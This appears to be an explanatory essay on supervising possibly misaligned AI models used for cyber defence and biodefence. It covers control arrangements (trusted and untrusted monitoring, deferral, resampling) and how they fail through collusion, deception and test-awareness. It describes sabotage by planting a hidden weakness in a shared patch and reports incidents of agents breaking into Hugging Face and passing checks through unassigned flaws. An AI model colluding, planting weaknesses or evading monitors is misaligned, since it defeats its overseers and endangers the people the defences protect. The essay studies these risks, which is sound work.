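# Using possibly misaligned AI models for cyber defence and biodefence under supervision

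## What untrusted models, defensive work and supervision mean

In cyber defence, AI models now search software for flaws that an intruder could exploit and write patches to fix them. In biodefence, they help to design countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests) and to check orders for synthetic DNA before a company makes it. The most capable models are the most useful for this defensive work, but they are also the hardest to oversee. A developer who suspects that a model has goals of its own can either keep it away from the work or use it and supervise its actions and output. Researchers disagree about whether supervision makes using such a model safe enough.

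The use of untrusted models for defence has become a pressing question because the models have become good at the work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. Attackers can exploit such vulnerabilities if they learn of them before defenders repair them. Bengio and colleagues want research that steers the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, towards safety, often through AI systems that specialise in defence.

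### The balance-of-power argument

Some people hope that a balance of power would prevent an AI takeover. They expect many companies and governments to own capable AI systems, so if one system tried to seize control, the others would be patching the computers it was trying to break into and preparing a vaccine against the pathogen it was trying to release. They also argue that, historically, people, firms and states have held very unequal amounts of power, but a single actor has rarely held as much as four-fifths of it. They see no strong reason to expect AI systems to be different.

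The objection is that this assumes the defending systems are aligned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey guided by over 100 experts, defines alignment as the propensity of a model to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misaligned systems might cooperate against people instead of checking one another, which researchers call collusion. If they did, a country that had handed its defences to them would be worse off than one that had not.

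AI systems from rival companies could develop similar faults, because developers train them by broadly similar methods. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can go wrong: developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the model may learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Even if many models had such faults, that would not show that they shared a goal that conflicts with human ones, let alone that they would manage to cooperate.

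People who want to use AI for defence can reply without settling this point. A system that patches software contributes to the balance if its patches work. Its goals matter little as long as it is reliable on narrow tasks that people can check and cannot do much damage while doing them. But this reply concedes that competition among AI systems no longer protects anyone by itself. Protection then depends largely on people's ability to inspect results and limit what a system can access. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety research agenda. They plan to try to train a model that has the intended goals, and to add defences meant to limit the harm if the training fails.

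### Bad users and bad models

Suppose a hospital's login software keeps a nurse's session open after the nurse logs out of a shared terminal, so the next person to sit down can get back into the session and read patient records. Someone asks a capable model to deal with the flaw.

The person making the request may not work for the hospital, and may want to learn about the flaw in order to read the records. Shah and colleagues call this misuse, where a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Or the request may be genuine, but the model closes the hole and leaves another that serves some aim of its own. This is misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. If the patch locks out the night shift by accident, Shah and colleagues call it a mistake, and they expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing,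 to reduce that risk drastically.

A model can act "knowingly" without plotting. Shah and colleagues extend the word to cover an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training, while the definition in the International AI Safety Report omits knowledge and requires only a propensity to act against human intentions. The difference matters less to a supervisor than it might seem, because the supervisor reviews the patch that the model produces.

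Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. To guard against misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users, and run vetted-access programmes that give approved people a less restricted model. These measures don't help when an honest administrator gives the login code to a misaligned model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. They focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. A fully aligned system would pursue the goals of the people who control it, even malicious ones, whereas a misaligned system would be of little use to a malicious operator because the operator couldn't steer it. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk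 of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. For today's models, they claim only that the same tradeoff might exist, with less severe risks on both sides.

Defensive work raises both dangers. It is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves defence and attack. Shah and colleagues mention that Google's Big Sleep team used the Gemini model to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. They cite this as evidence that AI systems are getting better at cyberattacks, but defenders also want to find such flaws. In biology, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about key weaknesses in national strategies for responding to biological threats. The answer could help a health ministry plan, or help someone looking for a gap to exploit.

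Using a model for defence increases the danger from the model itself, because the defender has to give it access to the systems it defends. The International AI Safety Report lists three features of a setting that affect the risk of losing control of an AI system: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what actions it has permission to take. A hospital chatbot that tells visitors the ward opening hours scores low on all three. A model that repairs the hospital's login software reads the code that protects patient records and, unless someone restricts it, can change that code on the live system.

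### Trusted and untrusted models

An untrusted model is a capable model that nobody has shown to have good intentions, though it may in fact be well behaved. Shah and colleagues propose treating it as computer security specialists treat an untrusted insider. Its users would limit what it can reach, log what it does, look for unusual behaviour, and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it should not be able to affect anything else. Testing cannot easily settle whether to trust a model, because Bengio and colleagues report that some models can distinguish tests from real use and produce different outputs in each.

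A trusted model is one that its users judge very unlikely to work against them on purpose. It is usually a weaker model, which is part of why they trust it. Shah and colleagues suggest testing whether a model has the situational awareness and strategic reasoning it would need to collude; a model that lacks them may be fit to judge other models. A developer's previous generation of models could also serve as judges, to the extent that the developer succeeded in aligning them. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, also describes systems that are not agents and only estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to break a safety rule.

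Trust in this sense concerns a model's intentions, not its competence. A trusted model can still approve a bad patch because it does not understand the patch. Trust is also a matter of degree. The Singapore Consensus refers to "relatively trusted weaker systems" and lists as a core research gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AI systems.

### Safety and usefulness

The hospital could leave the model switched off, which would prevent the model from doing harm but leave the flaw unrepaired. If it instead let the model change the live system with nobody watching, it would get every repair the model can make but have no protection against a malicious one. Any form of supervision falls somewhere between these extremes and can be judged by its safety and its usefulness. Safety is how far the supervision limits the harm a misaligned model could do, and usefulness is how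 much of the model's good work it preserves.

Shah and colleagues explain that researchers measure the arrangement's usefulness by how it performs under standard conditions, and its safety by how it performs in the worst case, where the model really is misaligned. To simulate the worst case, a test team trains or instructs the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm and observes how often it succeeds. A good safety result therefore indicates that the supervision would probably hold if the model were misaligned, or at least that it held against this team, but not whether the model is aligned. The International AI Safety Report called the whole field, known as AI control, still "nascent" in February 2026.

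False alarms, legitimate actions that a monitor flags or blocks, link the two measures. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 10,000 changes to hospital software in a year, and 5 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will stop 4 bad changes, miss 1, and raise about 100 false alarms. Making the monitor more sensitive might catch the fifth, but it would also delay more good repairs. Because harmful changes are so rare in this example, even a fairly accurate monitor mostly flags harmless ones.

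### Four arrangements for one repair

The most obvious supervisor is a person who reads every patch. Bengio and colleagues point out in the safety report that human review is often impractical when decisions come too fast, and that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Common arrangements therefore use another model, or further answers from the same model, for part of the supervision.

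In **trusted monitoring**, a trusted model reviews what the untrusted model does, so people need to check only the doubtful cases. At the hospital, the strong model writes the patch, an older and weaker model reads it, and an engineer examines whatever the older model flags. This relies on the weaker model being able to recognise a bad patch that it could not have written, and it does not protect against problems too subtle for that model to detect.

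**Untrusted monitoring** uses a model as capable as the worker, and no more trusted, to review the worker's output. The hospital might have a second copy of the strong model read the patch. This reviewer can follow every line, but the hospital can't be sure that it is trying to protect the hospital, so the method relies on the two models not colluding.

Shah and colleagues argue that the overseer has an advantage because a reviewer that wants to protect a bad worker must stay silent almost every time. Even a reviewer that speaks up half the time will soon give the worker away. Overseers can also test the reviewer by showing it patches with known faults. The advantage is clear when the harm takes many steps. If the reviewer flags each bad patch with a probability of one half, independently of the rest, five bad patches in a row get past it only about 3 per cent of the time. But a single bad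 patch gets past it half the time, and in login software one may be enough to cause the harm.

**Deferral** gives the most sensitive step to a weaker trusted model instead of the untrusted one. The untrusted model might find and explain the flaw in the hospital's software, while the trusted model writes the few lines that decide when a session ends. If the trusted model isn't good enough to write those lines, the hospital may get a clumsier repair or none. Shah and colleagues also worry that a capable system may create a situation in which a less capable one cannot safely take over.

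With **resampling**, the hospital asks the untrusted model for the same patch several times. A monitor compares the versions, and the hospital installs the least suspicious one. If all of them look suspicious, an engineer has more reason to investigate. The method relies on some of the versions being harmless and on the monitor being able to tell which. It takes extra computing and time, and it helps little if every version contains the same well-hidden fault.

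A hospital can combine these arrangements by having a cheaper monitor pass the plainly harmless changes and send the rest to a more expensive one, then resampling or deferring whatever still looks wrong. It also has to decide how strongly to react to a flag. Shah and colleagues think shutting the model down has such large downsides that even a high-confidence flag should normally lead to an audit first. They also warn that doing nothing, which is the simplest safe response in many settings, is not always safe. With the login flaw, for example, the old sessions at the shared terminal remain open while the engineers argue about a blocked patch.

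## The case for using untrusted models under supervision

The hospital can leave its strongest model switched off, let it work freely, or use it under supervision. The case for supervision is a comparison of these options, and it has five steps:

1. Attackers will soon have models that can find software flaws and exploit them.
2. Defenders have only a short time to find and repair those flaws first.
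3. Nobody can yet show that the most capable models are aligned.
4. Much defensive work is narrow, and people can inspect its results before they rely on them.
5. Defenders therefore do better to use the best models under supervision than to abstain or to use them freely.

Developers' test results suggest how quickly attackers' tools could improve. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives the company's models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The score rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. By August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "high" in its risk framework. Attackers don't automatically get these models, but in *Introducing Trusted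 Access for Cyber* (2026) OpenAI expected many providers to offer models with strong cyber skills soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

How much time defenders have is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* cites a count by Google's threat intelligence group showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. People are clearly finding flaws faster, but many of them are defenders, and others can repair a flaw once it is disclosed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* offers better evidence of urgency. A team called Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the security company Wiz also found it. Since two defenders found the flaw independently, an attacker could have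 found it too. OpenAI sells defensive tools, though, so it has a commercial reason to stress urgency.

The alignment test results are encouraging but incomplete. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. The lower flag count is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors would have caught misaligned behaviour.

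A claimed software flaw offers the clearest example of inspection. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports to the people who maintain a program should include steps to reproduce the problem where possible. A security engineer also reviews any automated finding before OpenAI sends it. A maintainer who reproduces the failure can confirm the flaw without knowing why the model reported it. Researchers can likewise test a proposed vaccine in the laboratory before anyone receives it.

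Most of the argument depends on this ability to inspect. The threat from attackers is a reason to use capable models, and the doubt about alignment is a reason to be careful with them, but neither shows that a defender can do both. As an invented example, suppose a model's defensive work in a year is worth 100 more than what people and weaker trusted models would achieve without it, and the expected harm from unsupervised use (the chance that the model is misaligned times the damage it would then do) is 60. Unsupervised use is then worth 40, and not using the model is worth 0. If supervision takes resources worth 10, loses a fifth of the useful work and prevents all but a fifth of the expected harm, supervised use is worth 58, the most of the three.

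If the model had access to something more critical, so that the expected harm rose to 1,000, the same supervision would let through 200. The net result would be minus 130, which is worse than abstaining. Supervision would have to stop 93 per cent of the harm to break even. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where a failure would do moderate damage and people can catch most failures. It doesn't automatically apply to every task that someone might call defence.

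### A feedback loop for safety

A broader version of the argument is called "AI for AI safety". Its advocates worry that AI systems will increasingly do the research that makes AI more capable. Better systems would do that research better, so capabilities could rise very quickly. If safety research still depended mainly on human labour, it would fall behind unless developers held capabilities back for a long time.

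The advocates want to set up a competing loop in which people would do safety work with AI systems that are still safe to use, and the results would let them safely use somewhat more capable systems for more of the same work. "Safety" here covers techniques for controlling AI systems and shaping their goals, better ways to measure risk, and the ability to slow development when the risk is too high. The loop succeeds if it keeps pace with the growth in capability or gives people the means to restrain that growth.

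Cyber defence and biodefence are part of this plan because they make the world harder to attack. Well-patched software makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself off its developer's computers or seize computing power elsewhere. Cheap diagnostic tests and faster vaccine production reduce the damage a released pathogen could do. However, advocates regard automated alignment research as the most important use of AI labour, and its results are harder to inspect than a software patch.

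The plan requires models that are good enough to improve these defences radically but could not overpower humanity given the precautions in place. Advocates call this range of capability the "sweet spot". Its upper end depends partly on the precautions. A model that could escape from today's networks might not be able to escape from repaired ones, so defensive work can make it safe to use more capable models for further defensive work. The lower end may differ by task, since models might become useful for patching software well before they can do original alignment research.

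A model above this range could overpower people, and they would be relying on it to choose not to. Advocates of AI for AI safety don't expect supervision to be enough at that point. They think people would already need to have made real progress in shaping models' goals, partly with the help of earlier models. They therefore see supervised use as a temporary measure that helps people make progress on alignment.

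If developers can slow down only for a limited time, they have some reason to wait until this range, because they can then use models to improve safety during the extra time. But a developer who goes at full speed and plans to slow down at the last moment may fail to do so. An earlier slowdown might also make a later one easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating. Advocates accept that they have no decisive argument about the timing.

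There may be no range of capability in which models are useful enough but cannot yet overpower people. Development may also pass through that range too quickly to matter, or people may fail to get the models to do the useful work. Some critics conclude that people must first make radical progress on alignment themselves, perhaps after enhancing human intelligence. Advocates reply that it would be foolish to give up such a powerful source of labour before seriously trying to use it. People have begun using models to find software flaws, and the models are clearly capable enough to be useful, but nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to overpower people.

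### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

The practice closest to this position is OpenAI's vetted-access programme for security work. It began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, where "trusted" refers to the user, not the model. In April, OpenAI was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The most closely vetted participants got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in a limited preview in May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, OpenAI, 2026), and by summer the programme had become part of a larger one named Daybreak.

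OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers Daybreak has had since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models without the filters that normally screen security requests, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for security work, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. This model complies with many requests that the general models refuse. Red is for people whose authorised work includes building attacks to test defences.

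*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) explains that to join in April, an individual submitted a photo of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processed. That is not a high barrier. Max Justicz, a Blue member, told the journalist Fernholz that he had only uploaded a photo of his driver's licence (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). The terms limit members more than the identity check does. In the version OpenAI published when GPT-5.5 was its current model, members could test only systems they owned, operated or had explicit permission to test. They could not resell their access or build it into products for customers, and buying a contract did not guarantee them the most permissive model.

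OpenAI also limits some uses that it cannot see. Some business customers have agreements that stop the company from retaining their data, and OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might not be available on those terms. The company wants to know who is using such a model, in what environment and for what purpose.

These rules are mostly about bad users. In August, however, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It had a recent reason to mention both, because its own models had broken into the AI code repository Hugging Face in July. The August announcement included several measures that would help against a misaligned model working for an honest customer:

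- **Automatic review** examines an action before it happens if the action needs more permissions than the agent already has, and can block actions that pose a significant risk of destruction.
- **Scoped permissions** turn the customer's list of authorised systems and actions into limits that the software enforces.
- **Sandboxing** keeps the work away from sensitive live systems and the open internet.

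OpenAI recommended these measures but did not require them. It "strongly" encouraged customers to switch from full access to automatic review, using default settings, and listed sandboxing and scoped permissions as best practices. It did require every individual member to adopt a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal, from 1 September. In August, the programme's rules were therefore stricter about account theft than about the model's behaviour. The announcement also did not specify what carries out the automatic review, so customers could not tell from it whether this was trusted or untrusted monitoring.

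The autumn releases moved closer to the supervision that the argument calls for. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the security outlet CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI added monitoring for misalignment and made the model check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. The programme now also includes tools that find and repair flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that the testing agents work in isolated environments, a review system controls which applications they can reach, and engineers review and test each patch before adding it to the code.

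Other developers have made different choices about access. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model a week before GPT-5.4-Cyber and gave it a controlled release through Project Glasswing, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI let individuals apply from the start, and argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Google's Big Sleep, which found the SQLite flaw, is a team inside the company that built the model, so it has no outside users to vet. Limiting access makes supervision easier but leaves more defenders without the best tools.

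### What the models found and who confirmed it

One flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-15903, was in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. To run quickly, V8 leaves out safety checks that it has determined are unnecessary. It wrongly left out a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If the program then used that number to pick an item from a list, it could go past the end of the list and read or overwrite other data in a protected area of memory. An attacker would generally need another flaw to get beyond that area, and the model found one of those too. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the catalogued flaw. Google had its own reasons to check the report carefully, so its fix is stronger evidence than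 OpenAI's word alone.

OpenAI's largest claim in August was much harder to verify. It said it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core program, of a popular operating system. Each could help an intruder gain more control of a computer than they should have. OpenAI also reported three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It was still working with others to disclose and repair the flaws, and it named none of the products, so outsiders can't check the kernel count.

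Much more is known about a later run on the Linux kernel, which Android phones and many cloud servers use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) explains how it worked. In mid-October, agents running a then unreleased model picked out the 7 per cent of the code that mattered most for security and that users with few privileges could reach. Other agents reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. The agents then built working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. OpenAI traced these attacks to 948 distinct flaws, and the agents wrote a patch for each. The run cost about $1.2 million. The 948 flaws may include some of the 400 from August.

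The same article reports that in an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had worked through a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 attacks did take over the machine, so a test that checked only for success would have passed them. OpenAI added an independent check that each attack uses the intended flaw. Its researchers also review every attack, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the Linux maintainers.

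Repairs came more slowly than discoveries. When the ten-day scan and manual analysis ended, the main version of Linux had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299. The Vanguard USA reported that all the flaws had been patched, but Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had not yet sent all of its reports to the maintainers.

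It is also unclear how many of the repairs happened because of the model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The remaining 360 exactly matches the total of the 61 repaired flaws and the 299 under public discussion. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other people had already found those 360. If so, the 61 repairs confirm that the model found real flaws, but the maintainers might have repaired them without it.

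Several European agencies provide better evidence from outside OpenAI, although OpenAI's own *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports their results. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of those as genuine, but this doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws that now have published fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks the team had observed.

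Browser makers have confirmed other findings. GPT-6 Cyber helped to find 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high-severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes, according to Business Today. In an earlier case reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Mozilla repaired a flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Five of the six entries against Firefox then withdrew, possibly because those contestants had been relying on the same flaw.

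Together these results show that models are useful for finding real flaws and that people can often confirm them. They provide much less evidence about safety, because none came from a test in which a model tried to hide a flaw or slip a harmful change into a patch. A misaligned model could report hundreds of genuine flaws and deliberately leave one out.

The pace of the work also puts pressure on the people who are supposed to inspect it. Justicz told Fernholz that he gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as bad. Two hours later, it reported a severe flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running the Ubuntu operating system. The Debian Project, whose volunteers maintain the code, had to fix it. Fernholz reports that defenders can feel the AI companies have given them more new work than they have the resources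 to do. A growing backlog makes it more tempting to let a model check the patches as well as write them.

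## The case that supervision cannot stand in for alignment

Supervised use depends on people being able to check what a model produces. Some researchers think these checks fail where the stakes are highest, so supervising models that may have the wrong goals can't replace having models with the right ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, holds a strong version of this view. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that no AI output is both powerful enough to secure the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it.

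### Powerful outputs and checkable ones

Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the first developer can destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to. A careful developer can't stop them with a safe but weak system, so he thinks someone must use a powerful AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning every GPU, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

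Yudkowsky argues that people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything an AI's plan for a pivotal act would do. If they already knew how to carry out such an act, they could do it today without AI, so the plan must depend on something they don't know. And if they could foresee all its effects, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field, and too weak to have come up with the plan. He doesn't demand certainty, and says he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

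The argument is doubtful where it moves from "people couldn't have found this plan" to "people can't check it". A student who would never have found a proof can often follow it line by line. But in Yudkowsky's example, someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. Whether people can check an AI's work depends on whether they can follow it using what they already know.

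Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects much of it to be like the proof. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it. He also thinks no single act has to settle everything. AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, or by using up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Repairing insecure software seems to be an example of the last, since it leaves fewer computers to seize. But Christiano is talking about aligned systems here, so a supervisor who extends his hope to untrusted models has to rely on his claim about checking.

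Christiano says that he gives most of his disagreements without argument, and this one gets only a few sentences. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the researcher John Wentworth makes it the centre of his own disagreement with Christiano. He finds that if he assumes checking is generally easy, his views on AI mostly become Christiano's. He rejects that assumption because he thinks the intuition behind it comes from a special class of problems called NP. These are roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. People who spend their time on such problems will naturally find checking easier, because the class is defined by how quickly solutions can be checked.

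Everyday experience partly supports Christiano's comparison outside that class. A scientist may take months to write a paper that a colleague can judge in an afternoon. But psychologists also spent years building on published results that later failed to replicate. Checking those papers was far easier than writing them, and it still wasn't good enough. So even if checking a model's work is easier than producing it, a defender can rely on the check only if it catches enough of the faults that matter.

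### A repair to the login software

The hospital's login flaw is a useful test of both views. Suppose an untrusted model has written a repair that changes 30 lines of code. An engineer can check in a minute whether the flaw is gone by logging in as a nurse, logging out, and trying to open a patient record from the same terminal. The engineer can also replay an ordinary night's logins to check whether the repair locks anyone out. The model may have needed hours to trace the cause, so Christiano is right up to this point.

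The engineer also wants to know that the repair hasn't opened another way in. No single test can show this, because the repair has to be safe against anything someone might send to the login page. The repair is only 30 lines long, so reading it carefully will provide much of that assurance. If the model had instead rewritten the login system in 30,000 lines, testing for the old flaw would still take a minute, but searching for new ones could take months.

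In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expects people to struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a model, because it could contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. At the hospital, the second model might flag a dozen suspicious places in the 30,000 lines, and the engineer would check each one. This would make the search much shorter, but the engineer would still rely on the second model to flag every bug.

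Yudkowsky thinks such arrangements stop working once the models are intelligent enough to coordinate. The worker could offer the checker a share of whatever it hopes to gain, and in return the checker would let the bad design through. Christiano replies that realistic proposals mostly don't depend on what the models want. Developers can keep searching and training until they have a checker that raises compelling objections to other models' proposals. He also doubts that early systems will make deals by studying each other's code, because the systems will be too messy. His reply is most convincing for work like the login repair, where a person can confirm an objection and so knows which objections to reward.

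The example is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he would expect a 30-line repair to be easy to check and not to save the world. He and Christiano disagree about whether a great many such repairs would together achieve much. Yudkowsky thinks that useful but weak measures leave some other developer free to build the fatal system a few months later. A hospital worried about thieves can ignore this dispute, because the repair is worth having either way, but it matters much more to anyone counting on well-patched software to contain a hostile AI.

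### Weaknesses that stay hidden until an attack

Most work gives its users some feedback. If a model draws up a bad rota for the wards, nurses will complain within a week. But a defence can look perfect until someone attacks it. A repaired login page with a hidden weakness lets staff in and keeps visitors out until someone who knows about the weakness uses it, and by then the hospital has lost the records that the repair was meant to protect.

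Christiano is optimistic about checking, but he includes a similar problem in a list of difficulties for alignment. He writes that many bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years, by which time the world may be too complex for people to judge them. Developers who train a model on observed results would then reward bad actions along with good ones.

A misaligned model could do more harm than the ordinary programmers whose hidden weaknesses hospitals already survive, because it could choose where a weakness goes and put it in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals install repairs from the same model. If an accidental fault gets past the reviewers in 1 per cent of hospitals, about 10 hospitals will be exposed, each to a different fault, and they will probably discover this at different times. Suppose instead that the model deliberately puts one weakness into a component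 that all 1,000 hospitals share, and the reviewers have a 1 per cent chance of missing it. The average number of exposed hospitals is still 10, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no hospital is exposed and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are, on a day that the attacker can pick.

The harm from a hidden weakness depends on who the hospital is defending against. Any thief who finds the original flaw can exploit it, but far fewer can exploit a weakness that only the model knows about. If thieves are the main danger, even a sabotaged repair may therefore leave the records safer than before. If the danger is the model itself, or other AI systems that might cooperate with it, the repair keeps out everyone except the adversary. Untrusted models are therefore least suitable for defending against AI takeover, which is their purpose in the balance-of-power argument.

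A model that fails to report a flaw does less harm than one that plants a weakness, because the flaw already existed. The hospital is worse off only if it takes the lack of a report as proof that the software has no flaws and stops looking.

Supporters of supervision have two good replies. First, defenders can pay testers to break into the repaired system before anyone hostile tries, which provides some of the feedback that daily use doesn't. This works better against accidents than against sabotage, because testers tend to look where faults usually occur. Second, hospitals and banks already manage untrusted insiders by reviewing their changes and limiting their access. But two employees seldom share a secret aim, whereas every copy of a misaligned model might. That is a reason to use reviewers and testers that don't come from the same model, and to avoid having one model repair the same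 component for everyone.

### When the next model arrives

Suppose the hospital's arrangement has worked for three years. The model has written 1,000 repairs, and the reviewers have found nothing worse than clumsy code. Then the developer releases a much stronger model, and the hospital adopts it without changing anything else. The good record belongs to the old model, the engineers are no better at reading code, and the trusted model that reviews the patches is now further behind the model that writes them. The hospital may now have too little supervision.

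Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not appear until a model is dangerous, and that others may come back after developers have apparently fixed them. One of his examples is a model that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. He guesses, while admitting his ignorance, that this problem might emerge about halfway through the sequence of problems. If so, around half of the problems would first appear after models had begun to hide things. Even a much smaller share would make good behaviour in weaker models poor evidence about stronger ones.

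Christiano replies that developers can study deception before it arises naturally in a dangerous system. They can move on to the later problems once they have solved it, and he argues that those problems hardly matter if they fail, because the deception is already fatal. He also expects no drastic leap in intelligence, because developers can keep training their models as capability gradually increases. This suggests that a supervisor should retest the arrangement at every release, using the previous year's model to help check the new one.

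Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about the long run. Christiano agrees that AI will eventually be far more capable than people, and that there may be little time between weak systems and very strong ones. He thinks people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm. He hopes for something like the "sweet spot" of AI for AI safety, where models greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks the hard part is stopping there in time.

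OpenAI, which supervises some of the most capable models in use, writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safeguards such as its automated classifiers "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase. These classifiers read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop whatever looks unauthorised. The company calls them a second layer of defence and wants future models to be so well aligned that they never set the safeguards off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

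Supervisors can point out that Astra also stayed within its authorised scope more reliably in OpenAI's tests. Some supervision, like the engineer's login test, doesn't require reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. A comparison between two models is weak evidence of a general decline, but it is a reason to doubt any plan that assumes today's monitoring will work equally well on next year's model.

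### Slowing development and holding models back

If supervision can't keep up with capability, developers could slow capability down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for two reasons. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face showed him what misaligned agents would do with their current abilities. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

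The break-in is evidence for supervision as well as for slowing down. OpenAI tested its safeguards afterwards and believes that the ones it used for released products at the time would have prevented the incident, though this is the company's judgement of its own work. If it is correct, the July agents broke out because OpenAI hadn't applied the supervision it already had, and the incident is little evidence of how well the same safeguards would work against stronger agents.

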